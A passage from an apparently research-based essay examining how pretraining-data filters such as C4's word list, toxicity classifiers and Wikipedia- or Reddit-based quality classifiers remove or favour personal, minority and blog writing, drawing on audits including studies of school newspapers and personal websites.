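| Other | 7.2% | 1.0 | 2.0% |

These large differences are the best evidence that C4's word list removed insiders' writing. But African American English made up only about 0.1% of the pages even before the team applied the list, so most of its scarcity must come from the supply of pages, the other rules, or the dialect model, which may work less well on web pages than on tweets.

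Dialect is also an imperfect guide to who wrote a text. A Black historian's essay in standard English would count as White-aligned, and a fan site that reprints hip hop lyrics might count as African American English no matter who runs it. The 42% figure therefore describes informal writing and song better than it describes Black authors' work as a whole.

### Who uses listed words

Writers who belong to a group often have more reason to use listed words than people who write about it formally. A gay man telling friends about his first relationship will probably mention sex, perhaps in slang, while a newspaper's editors would tone down the same story. Members of a group may also use a slur among themselves as a term of affection. Dodge and colleagues cite research in which a reclaimed slur was less offensive coming from a Black speaker than from a white one. A word-list filter checks only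 the words, not who used them, so it deletes text from both speakers.

However, formal writing also contains banned words. "Sex" is on the list, and medical papers routinely report participants' age and sex. The deleted pages in the audit included scientific and medical texts and legislative debates about same-sex marriage, most of them presumably in the third person. Among pages about sexuality and health, the rule may have removed as many outsider accounts as insider ones.

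This would be fairly easy to check, because Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without the word-list filter. A researcher could sort the 30 million deleted documents by format and count the personal blogs, then do the same for the documents that stayed. Until someone does, the claim that the list disfavored first-person accounts as such is plausible but unproved.

### Classifiers that rated "I am a gay man" as toxic

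Some developers train a classifier to recognize abusive text instead of matching words. A classifier can in principle take context into account, but early ones often failed to. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

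The cause was the mix of comments in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then nearly six in ten comments containing "gay" were toxic:

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which probably made the classifier more likely to label a brief statement about oneself as toxic.

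*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg et al., 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. This bias has little to do with the word "I". Such a classifier would penalize both a sociologist and a diarist for writing "gay", although the diarist may use the word more often.

Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding to the training data 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They tested the retrained classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting different identity words into the same templates. The AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not help. Because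 the new passages were encyclopedic, they added calm uses of the word "gay" but no examples of gay people talking about themselves.

Jigsaw used the same technique in later versions of Perspective, its public toxicity classifier. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares the first version with the sixth and finds that the bias against "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual" had shrunk but not disappeared. So the result for "I am a gay man" no longer fairly describes such classifiers, though the 2026 audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* still found filters that flagged mentions of transgender people too often.

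### Which groups lose text under harm filters

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers remove harmful text. They found eight approaches, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and lists of banned websites. For ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the developers didn't report a method. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have shifted their efforts from filtering pretraining data to correcting models after pretraining.

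They then tested seven filters on five samples from the August 2024 Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. A program found mentions of people by name and looked them up in a list of 10.8 million people drawn from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts. It recorded each person's gender and whether they were of Western or "post-colonial" origin, a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions, and the table gives the percentage that each filter removed.

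| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
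| Likeness to OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

Under all five harm filters, a group of women lost the most. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe this as a systematic increase in women's underrepresentation, but the effect is small. The Shutterstock list had the largest effect, and it reduced Western women's share of all mentions only from 17.3% to 17.0%, a selection ratio of 0.98. The two quality filters that score text by its similarity to a reference corpus removed far more text, and they removed more mentions of men.

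The Shutterstock list probably had a larger effect in C4 than these figures suggest, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the sentences that contained a listed word, whereas C4's filter removed the entire page.

The occupations of the people in the removed text help explain the gap between women and men. Among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Among Western men, the same five occupations were the most common in both the removed and the unfiltered text. Much of the removed text about women may therefore have been pornography and its publicity, which seldom consists of women's accounts of their own lives. Some of the removed text about men may have been filtered only because it contained the name Dick, since "dick" was the listed word that matched most often.

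The experiment doesn't separate text by members of a group from text about them. A sentence about the novelist Toni Morrison counts as a mention of a post-colonial woman whether a Black woman or a white man wrote it. A private person's diary usually isn't counted, because diarists call themselves "I" and few have a Wikidata entry. The study therefore measures how filters affect the coverage of well-known people, most of it in the third person, and doesn't show how they affect first-person accounts.

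### The case for harm filters

Developers have good reasons to filter out harmful text. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl, even after filtering. Much hate speech targets the same groups whose own writing the filters also remove. If a corpus keeps all this material, a model may learn about lesbians mainly from pornography made for men and about Muslims mainly from people who hate them.

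Quality filters are not a substitute for harm filters. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the filter based on OpenWebText, it kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones. Relying on either quality filter would therefore slightly raise the concentration of flagged text.

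The audit of C4 can be read as support for the word list. If its small sample is representative, dropping the list would restore three to four offensive or sexual pages for every harmless page that mentions lesbians, and nearly two for every harmless page that mentions gay men. Many of the restored pages would be the worst kind of outsider account. The list could therefore have raised the share of C4's pages about these groups that insiders wrote, even while deleting thousands of insiders' pages.

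Dodge and colleagues nevertheless advise against word lists. They argue mainly that a word's meaning depends on its context and on who uses it, and that hateful writers can easily avoid the listed words. Orr, citing an investigation by the *Washington Post*, notes that C4 contains text from white supremacist and anti-transgender sites. A word list can let through a politely worded column hostile to transgender people but remove a transgender woman's frank account of her own body. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that, in earlier research, removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at recognizing toxicity.

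Developers can avoid some of this loss without giving up on filtering. FineWeb's developers removed adult content by website address and adopted some of C4's rules, but not the bad-word rule. A personal blog that mentions sex can pass such a filter, although a sex educator's entire site could be removed if it is wrongly listed as an adult site. Removing single sentences, as the Italian developers did, keeps most of a memoir but cuts its frankest passages.

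## GPT-3, CCNet and LLaMA: pages chosen for likeness to Wikipedia

Between 2019 and 2023, several developers began scoring web pages by how closely they resembled text the developers already trusted. Each method used Wikipedia differently. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia articles, books and Reddit-linked pages from ordinary web pages. Facebook researchers built CCNet, which measures how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts a page's wording. For LLaMA, Meta (formerly Facebook) added a classifier that recognizes the kind of page Wikipedia cites. If any quality filters drop first-person accounts, these are likely to be among them.

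### GPT-3's classifier and its lottery

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) filtered 41 monthly batches of Common Crawl with logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words on a page and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The positive examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the negative examples from unfiltered Common Crawl. Words that are more common in the positive examples tend to raise a page's score. Wikipedia's articles would lower the weight of "I", but the novels in the book collection and the Reddit-linked essays in WebText use it often, so nobody could have predicted whether "I" would count against a page.

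The developers didn't set a fixed cutoff. For each page, their program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with a parameter, α, of 9, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the page's score. In NumPy, the software library that supplied the random numbers, this distribution starts at zero, and the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻⁹. Substituting 1 minus the score for *x* gives:

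chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

The table works this out for several scores, and adds a milder setting that another team chose.

| Page's score | Chance of keeping it, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of keeping it, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% | 13% |

Brown and colleagues wanted to keep mostly high-scoring pages, along with a few that were unlike their examples. Their random selection reliably keeps some of these unusual pages only when they come from a large group. If a group has 100,000 blog posts that score 0.1, about 310 of them will survive. If it has 50 such posts, the chance that any survive is only one in seven.

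Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The filtered pages made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix, and nearly all the rest came from the reference corpora: 22% from an expanded WebText, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. GPT-3 therefore learned from both the reference texts and web pages that resembled them.

### Classifiers for Reddit-linked pages

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), an open corpus, used this method with two changes. It set α to 3, and its only positive examples were pages from OpenWebText2, which Reddit users had linked to. Wikipedia was not used in the filter. The filter kept 24% of pages, and would have kept 6% with GPT-3's value of α.

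With such a classifier, a blog that nobody has linked to can pass if its wording resembles that of pages popular on Reddit. Those popular pages come disproportionately from the news media. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) counted the domains in OpenWebText, the replica of WebText. The BBC and the *Guardian* each supplied 1.5% of the documents, and the ten largest domains, nearly all of them news outlets, together supplied just over a tenth. Blogging platforms such as Tumblr and Medium were also among the most common sites. Reddit's voters were not typical of the public either, since 71% of the site's users in 2016 were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

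Strict filtering may not produce better models. For *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao filtered Common Crawl at six settings of α between 1 and 8, made a 40-gigabyte training set from each, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on them. Gururangan and colleagues report that aggressive filtering made the models worse at the tasks Gao tested. A developer who loosened the filter to improve a model would also let in more of the low-scoring diaries.

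### CCNet's perplexity score

CCNet needs no negative examples. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained a simple language model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. The model estimates the probability of each token from the four tokens before it, based on how often such sequences occur in Wikipedia. The score is the model's perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the four tokens before it) ]

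A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. Text with lower perplexity resembles Wikipedia more closely. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Text | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in | 0.02, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 8 |
| She was so scared | 0.02, 0.2, 0.005, 0.001 | 84 |
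| I was so scared | 0.001, 0.2, 0.005, 0.001 | 178 |

Changing "She" to "I" doubles the perplexity, while changing "born in" to "so scared" multiplies it by ten. With these numbers, a third-person story about fear would score much worse than a third-person biography, and the same story in the first person would score worse still.

Wenzek and colleagues ran CCNet on the February 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, which yielded 706 million English documents. They divided each language's documents by perplexity into three equal parts called the head, middle and tail, so which part a page falls into depends on how it compares with other pages in the same language, not on a fixed standard.

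Journalism and other well-written text ended up in the head. The tail received lists of keywords, but also some good text whose vocabulary was very different from Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues give the examples of blog comments that read like speech and specialist forums full of jargon. On a forum for people with diabetes, members might write about "hypos" and compare brands of insulin pump. Some of this jargon marks distinctions that matter to the members. Wenzek and colleagues don't give a count of such pages, so their examples show that CCNet can put personal writing in the tail, but not how often.

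CCNet also tested the three parts by training word representations on each and using them to solve analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Rome is to what?" In English, the head scored 77.9%, the middle 74.2% and the tail 62.0%. Questions about countries and capitals suit text that resembles an encyclopedia, but the head also did best on questions about grammar.

Even so, Wenzek and colleagues did not remove any documents for scoring poorly, because some might be useful for particular purposes. They sorted the pages in CCNet and left later developers to decide which parts to use.

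### LLaMA's classifier for cited pages

For its LLaMA models, Meta ran five snapshots of Common Crawl through CCNet, which removed low-quality pages based on their perplexity (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). The company then trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages. Meta discarded every page that the classifier didn't label as a reference, whereas GPT-3's filter kept some low-scoring pages at random.

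Wikipedia cites newspaper reports, journal papers and government documents, which differ from its own articles. A newspaper interview, for example, can contain long first-person passages. A page therefore had to pass two different filters, one based on Wikipedia's prose and the other on its sources. A blog post written like a magazine feature might pass both, but a chatty one could fail either.

These filters applied to 67% of LLaMA's training mix. Another 15% came from C4, which Touvron and colleagues included because combining differently processed versions of Common Crawl had improved performance in early experiments. A personal blog that the Wikipedia-based filters rejected could still get in through C4 if it contained no banned words and met C4's other rules. Wikipedia itself made up 4.5% of the mix, and training went through it about two and a half times.

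### Why Wikipedia is written in the third person

Wikipedia's articles are impersonal because its rules require it. Under its no original research policy, an editor with epilepsy can't add an unsourced description of what she feels before a seizure. She has to cite a reliable publication that already describes it, and her own blog generally won't count because it is self-published.

Under the policy, articles should also rely mainly on secondary sources, which analyze primary ones and are usually at least one step removed from an event. Primary sources, such as diaries, blogs and witnesses' accounts, are close to the event and offer "an insider's view" of it. An editor may cite a published memoir for plain facts that any reader could check in it, but may not interpret it without a secondary source. Editors should not base an entire article on primary sources.

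Editors must also write from a neutral point of view, which limits how much of their own opinion they can include. One of Wikipedia's advice pages says it is hard to be neutral when writing about oneself, and calls excessive references to autobiographical sources unacceptable. The no original research policy quotes co-founder Jimmy Wales as saying that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in an ancillary article. If the members of a small community understand themselves differently from everyone who has published on them, Wikipedia will mostly carry the outsiders' version.

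These rules make sense for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, because readers can't check what a stranger claims to have felt. But Wikipedia's editors didn't write them to select text for a corpus that is supposed to cover human writing in general.

The rules restrict what editors can draw on but not who can edit, so an article can still be an insider account. However, Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately men, that rural people are underrepresented among them, and that a relatively small group writes most of the content. Some groups therefore have many fewer members writing about them on Wikipedia than others do.

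Under Wikipedia's sourcing rules, peer-reviewed journals, university-press books and mainstream newspapers are among the most reliable sources. Pages from them were therefore probably common among the positive examples for LLaMA's classifier, and personal blogs were probably rare.

### Perspective on Reddit and Wikipedia

*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, June 2026) measured how differently Wikipedia and more personal sources describe events, using Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. One measure was focalization, the degree to which a text presents events through someone's perspective. "The patient waited two hours" has almost none, while "Two hours in, I had read the same poster nine times" has a lot. The scale runs from 1, for a purely external description, to 5, for a passage in which every detail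 comes through one person's perceptions and feelings.

The researchers rated about 400 passages by hand. They then had a language model label 25,000 more, trained a smaller classifier on those labels, and ran it on about 13 million three-sentence passages from 3.7 million documents. The classifier's focalization ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 0.56 points on passages it hadn't seen.

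Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, scored high on focalization and conflict but lower on temporal grounding, which measures how firmly a passage is set in a particular time. Wikipedia scored low on focalization and conflict but higher on temporal grounding. Among formats, personal blogs, comment sections, user reviews and creative writing scored high on focalization. Wenzek and colleagues had found blog comments, among other texts, in CCNet's tail.

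Passages that revealed people's thoughts and feelings also tended to be a little less specific about times and places (correlation −0.23). This suggests another reason a model of Wikipedia might score personal writing poorly, since encyclopedias routinely include dates and place names, while a diarist writing for herself has less need to state the year.

Focalization differs from grammatical person. A novel that follows its heroine's thoughts as "she" can score 5, while a software tutorial that begins "I will show you how to install this" would score close to 1. Johnson and colleagues also oversampled narrative, choosing about three-quarters of the passages because a classifier had identified them as stories, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common any feature is in Dolma as a whole. If the oversampling applied equally to every source, though, the contrast is more striking,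 because even Wikipedia's most story-like passages are told from outside.

The study didn't test any filters, but its dataset could help someone do so. Dolma keeps CCNet's three parts separate, and the sample includes 1.5 million passages from the head, 2.4 million from the middle and 2.0 million from the tail. If CCNet's score penalizes personal perspective, focalization should rise from head to tail. The oversampling would weaken this comparison because it evens out how many stories each part contains. A fairer test would use only the passages that the researchers drew without regard to narrative.

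### School newspapers scored by a replica of GPT-3's filter

Gururangan and colleagues came closer to testing a filter on people's own writing. They used articles from the websites of American high school newspapers because they wanted many different authors whose backgrounds they could estimate. After cleaning, they had 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, published between 2010 and 2019. They matched each school to census data for its area and to official statistics on its students.

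OpenAI hadn't released its GPT-3 filter, so researchers built a replica from the published description. The positive examples were equal parts OpenWebText, Wikipedia and the book collection Books3, and the negative examples came from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The replica classified 91.7% of held-out documents correctly. It generally scored articles from school newspapers lower than professional news. An interview with a graduating student about her plans and favorite memories scored 0.001, while a report on football player Colin Kaepernick's Nike advertisement scored 0.99.

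These two articles differ in subject, tone and format as well as in their use of "I". To separate such influences, Gururangan and colleagues ran one regression on the scores of 10,000 opinion pieces and another on the average scores of 968 schools. In the table, 1 point equals 0.01 on the filter's scale from 0 to 1.

| Difference | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|
| **Opinion pieces** | |
| About Trump and the election, not food | +35 |
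| About sports, not food | +25 |
| About music, not food | +11 |
| About Christmas and clothes, not food | −6 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Contains a first- or second-person pronoun | −5 |
| Contains a third-person pronoun | +2 (not statistically significant) |
| **School averages** | |
| County entirely rural, not entirely urban | −7 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1 |
| Share of adults with degrees 17 points higher | +1 |
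| Four times as many students | +1 |

The pronoun result is direct evidence that GPT-3's filter disfavored the first person, at least in this kind of writing. A five-point drop in score, from 0.90 to 0.85, lowers an article's chance of surviving GPT-3's lottery from 42% to 28%. A drop from 0.50 to 0.45 lowers it from 2.6% to 1.9%. The penalty would therefore remove between a quarter and a third of the articles that would otherwise have survived. This is a rough estimate, since the replica's scores may not match those of OpenAI's own classifier.

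The pronoun measure is also crude. It counts an editorial that addresses its readers once as "you" the same as a student's account of her parents' divorce. The penalty for a true first-person account could be well above five points if the filter penalizes each "I" separately, or below five if the penalty comes mainly from "you".

### The filter's scores and human judgments of quality

A penalty for personal writing might be acceptable if the filter reliably picked out better texts. Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores with three kinds of human judgment. They collected 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores. One article that scored 0.93 falsely claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people. A hostile and inaccurate report about a minority could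 presumably also pass if it read like news.

Literary prizes didn't predict the scores either. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, nonfiction and novels scored higher than poetry and plays, which scored lower than even amateur fan fiction. This is probably because the filter's positive examples included many novels. Since the filter can give high scores to long books full of feeling and private thought, its low scores for students' personal pieces can't come from a general tendency to score writing about inner life poorly.

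The third comparison used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the graders' marks (0.12) but varied widely with the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74. Essays on whether it is best to travel with a tour group averaged 0.05, and Gururangan and colleagues point out that this question tends to draw out personal experiences. But essays on whether students should learn ideas or facts averaged 0.04, and that question invites argument at least as much as anecdote. The vocabulary of advertising seems to explain the high score better than a lack of personal stories does.

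### Style, topic and social class

The opinion pieces suggest that topic mattered more than grammatical person. A student who wrote in the first person about the presidential election would lose five points for the pronoun but gain 35 for the topic, compared with a classmate who wrote about a restaurant. Length also mattered, and by the regression's estimate a 1,600-word essay would score 26 points higher than a 200-word post on the same topic. Many first-person accounts are short and concern family, school or food, so a filter like GPT-3's could remove a lot of them even if it ignored the word "I".

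Each factor related to social class had a smaller effect, but the effects add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points in average score between a small school in a wholly rural county, where a fifth of adults have degrees, and a school four times its size in a wholly urban county, where three-fifths have degrees and homes cost four times as much. That gap is more than twice the penalty for pronouns. The estimates for individual factors are uncertain, however, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Home values were no longer statistically significant once Gururangan and colleagues added the schools' racial makeup, and neither home values nor rural location was significant once they added the county's Republican vote. The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant association with the scores.

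Class may also affect scores through topic and style. The regression on schools didn't hold topic constant, so urban schools might score higher because their students write more about national politics and less about homecoming dances. Gururangan and colleagues expected richer schools to produce more formal, professional-sounding articles, in which case style would connect class to scores. A single regression on individual articles that included topic, length, pronouns and the school's circumstances could separate these explanations better.

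The remedy depends on the main cause. If it is topic, developers can rank pages within each topic, as the Olmo 3 team did, so that a student's piece about food is compared only with other writing about food. If it is style, ranking within topics won't help much. Rewriting a page as a Wikipedia article might help its facts pass the filter, but it would remove the writer's own voice.

Tests on school newspapers can't show how much these filters affect personal writing on the wider web, because the writers are all American teenagers, teachers may have edited their work, and even the opinion pieces are often about public affairs. Lucy and colleagues tested filters more broadly, on websites where individuals introduce themselves.

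## AboutMe: ten filters tested on personal and organizational websites

Lucy and colleagues' study of 10.3 million websites provides the strongest evidence that quality filters don't simply penalize personal writing. Many sites have a page introducing whoever runs them, and the researchers used these pages to find out whose writing filters remove. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". They kept sites with exactly one such page and randomly selected one other page from each.

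AboutMe used each site's about page to identify who ran the site, and ran the filters on a random page from the same site. Suppose a woman describes herself on her about page as a nurse and a mother of three, and the random page is her recipe for lentil soup. The study would count each filter's score for the recipe toward the averages for nurses, mothers and individuals.

The researchers counted a site as an individual's if the address contained "about-me" or "bio", and as an organization's if it contained "about-us". They sorted the rest with a pronoun-based classifier. In total, this gave 2.6 million individuals and 7.7 million organizations. They used a second model to find the roles that individuals gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "mom", and compared the 780 most common ones. They also grouped the sites into 50 topics by the vocabulary of their about pages, and named each topic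 after its most typical words, such as "law, legal" or "blog, like".

Four of the ten filters identify English pages, and the other six measure quality. Five of those six score how closely a page resembles a reference corpus. These are replicas of the GPT-3, Pile and LLaMA classifiers, CCNet's perplexity score, and a classifier that uses only Wikipedia as its reference. The sixth is a set of rules from DeepMind.

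### The Gopher rules

DeepMind's researchers wrote these rules for a language model called Gopher. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), they explain that they wanted simple rules anyone could understand, and that they avoided classifiers trained on Wikipedia or Reddit-linked pages because these might favor one demographic group or erase some dialects. Adding the rules greatly improved the results of 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on small samples of web text.

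The table gives the percentage of pages in AboutMe that break each rule. A page can break several.

| A page must have | Organizations' pages that fail | Individuals' pages that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Between 50 and 100,000 words | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Little repetition of lines or phrases | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| At least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | 10.1% | 8.6% |
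| A letter in at least 80% of its words | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| No more than 30% of its lines ending in an ellipsis | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| An average word length of 3 to 10 characters | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| No more than one hash sign, or one ellipsis, per ten words | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No more than 90% of its lines starting with a bullet point | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| **All of the above** | **28.3%** | **25.9%** |

The repetition rule has several limits. For example, a page fails if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if its most common two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of its characters. A poem with a long refrain might fail, but so would a shop page that repeats "add to cart" under every product.

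Overall, the rules slightly favor individuals, with a selection ratio of about 1.02. Ordinary sentences about one's own life contain plenty of words like "the" and "to". Only the limits on ellipses and hash signs removed more individuals' pages than organizations', perhaps because individuals use more hashtags and end more lines with ellipses. These limits affect very few pages.

Individuals whose sites consist mostly of pictures lost a much larger share of their pages. The rules removed 42% of the pages on jewelry designers' sites and 38% of those on illustrators' sites, usually because a page had too few words. They removed only 19% of the pages in the "blog, like" topic, which tied with "law, legal" for the lowest rate of any topic.

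Developers still use these rules. *GneissWeb* (2025), the paper on IBM's filter, lists them among the steps that produced FineWeb, and *FLUX* (2026) describes a newer data pipeline that uses the same thresholds. The rules remove far more from a raw crawl than from AboutMe. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that the repetition limits alone leave 45.3% of Common Crawl's tokens and the common-word rule alone leaves 50.4%. One reason is that a raw crawl contains many languages, while the pages in AboutMe had already passed a check for English.

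### Individuals gained under every quality filter

Lucy and colleagues applied the five filters based on a reference corpus at two thresholds, a strict one that kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages and a lenient one that dropped only the bottom tenth. Individuals ran 25% of the sites, but their pages made up more than 25% of the top tenth under each of these filters. The researchers had expected organizations to do better.

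| Filter's standard | Used for | Individuals' share of the top tenth | Selection ratio | Topics in which individuals score significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | GPT-3 | 37.0% | 1.5 | 46 of 50 |
| Reddit-linked pages | The Pile | 34.5% | 1.4 | 43 of 50 |
| Wikipedia (classifier) | Part of several mixed standards | 30.3% | 1.2 | 30 of 50 |
| Wikipedia (perplexity) | CCNet | 30.3% | 1.2 | 47 of 50 |
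| Pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA | 27.6% | 1.1 | 16 of 50 |

Part of individuals' advantage comes from topic. Organizations run most of the sites in the lowest-scoring topics, such as "products, quality" and "online, store". But individuals also scored higher than organizations within most topics, except under the filter based on pages that Wikipedia cites, where they scored significantly higher in only 32% of topics. The other 68% include topics with no clear difference between the two groups.

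Individuals' pages also tend to be longer, repeat themselves less, and contain fewer "words" without letters. Lucy and colleagues use regressions to separate these influences, and measure scores in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary).

With topic, region and length held constant, an individual's page scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than an organization's under the GPT-3 replica, slightly less than the 0.14 gain from doubling a page's length. Topic had a much larger effect. Compared with pages from art sites, pages from news sites scored 0.41 higher and pages from cleaning or repair companies scored 0.57 lower. The advantage for individuals was 0.09 under the Reddit-based filter and about 0.05 under the two filters based on Wikipedia alone. Under the filter for cited pages, individuals scored 0.03 lower than organizations.

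So there is little sign that the filters generally penalize individuals, even when Wikipedia is the only standard. The preference for individuals is also weak. In the GPT-3 replica, all the factors in the regression together explained only 12% of the variation in scores.

### Filters for English

Individuals gained most under fastText, a widely used language detector that scores how likely each page is to be English. They made up 41.7% of the top-scoring tenth. But this figure has little practical importance, because developers don't use language detectors so strictly. A page needed a score of 0.97 to reach the top tenth, while LLaMA's developers accepted anything above 0.5 and those of RefinedWeb, a web corpus, accepted anything above 0.65. A cutoff of 0.65 would remove slightly less than the bottom tenth. When Lucy and colleagues removed the bottom tenth, individuals' share of the sites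 rose only from 25.0% to 25.5%.

Language detectors have a larger effect on writers outside the main English-speaking countries. CLD2, the detector used for the Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site associated with Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages are entirely in English but contain many local names, which detectors can mistake for another language. Others mix languages. For example, a detector could remove a Chinese student's whole page about her year abroad because she wrote it partly in English and partly in Chinese, even though she and her friends may normally write that way.

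### Blogs at both ends of the scale

The "blog, like" topic covers about 1.7% of the sites. Their about pages often use words such as "blog", "like" and "love". The topic leaves out many blogs, since one about cooking would probably fall under the food topic. If a filter neither favored nor penalized the topic, a tenth of the topic's pages would score in the filter's top tenth and a tenth in its bottom tenth.

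| Filter's standard | "Blog, like" pages in the top tenth | In the bottom tenth | Selection ratio if only the top tenth stays | Selection ratio if only the bottom tenth goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-linked pages | 18% | 16% | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | 16% | 16% | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | 14% or less | 21% | 1.4 or less | 0.88 |

Whether the Reddit-based filter favors blogs depends on the cutoff, because it places unusually many of them at both ends of its scale. A strict cutoff would nearly double their share of the corpus, and a lenient one would slightly reduce it.

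The topic probably contains very different kinds of blog. If a coder and a quilter both introduce themselves by saying how much they love blogging, both sites could be assigned to it. Under the Reddit-based filter, 28% of pages from self-described coders' sites scored in the top tenth, while 21% of pages from quilters' sites scored in the bottom tenth.

The Pile's developers selected pages at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of using a fixed cutoff. In Lucy and colleagues' replica, a page needed a score of about 0.43 to reach the top tenth, and the bottom tenth scored below 0.01. By the Pile's formula, a page scoring 0.43 had a 26% chance of being kept, and one at the very bottom had a 13% chance. Most pages in between had a chance not much above 13%, so falling into the bottom tenth hurt a blog's odds much less than reaching the top tenth helped them. The Pile's filter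 therefore probably raised the overall share of these blogs.

Of the three filters, the one for cited pages is the least favorable to blogs. It put 21% of the "blog, like" pages in its bottom tenth, a larger share than for any other topic. The classifier based on Wikipedia alone also gave this topic the lowest average score of all 50, after the researchers controlled for region, length and type of owner. This fits the suspicion that an encyclopedic standard disfavors personal writing, although the same classifier slightly favored individuals' pages in general.

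LLaMA's developers did use the filter for cited pages, but we can't infer from the 21% figure how many blogs they lost. The developers of RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, required a score of 0.25. In the replica, the bottom tenth of pages scored below 0.003 and the top tenth above 0.38. If the two classifiers' scores are comparable, RedPajama kept somewhat more than a tenth of its pages, which is much closer to the strict case than to the lenient one.

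### Mothers, quilters and home inspectors

People in some of the roles that lost the most pages often write about their own lives. The classifier based on Wikipedia put 18–20% of pages from self-described "mommas", "mamas", "mommies" and "mummies" in its bottom tenth, compared with 8% of all individuals' pages. The filter for cited pages put 25% of quilters' pages, 24% of crafters' and 21% of mommies' in its bottom tenth, compared with 11% of all individuals' pages.

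The result for mothers may have more to do with informal style than with motherhood. The far more common words "mother" and "mom" each appear on at least about 70,000 sites, but neither is among the ten most heavily removed roles for any filter. A woman who calls herself a "mommy" on her about page probably writes more casually elsewhere on the site. She may also write about children's clothes and birthday parties, which Wikipedia hardly covers.

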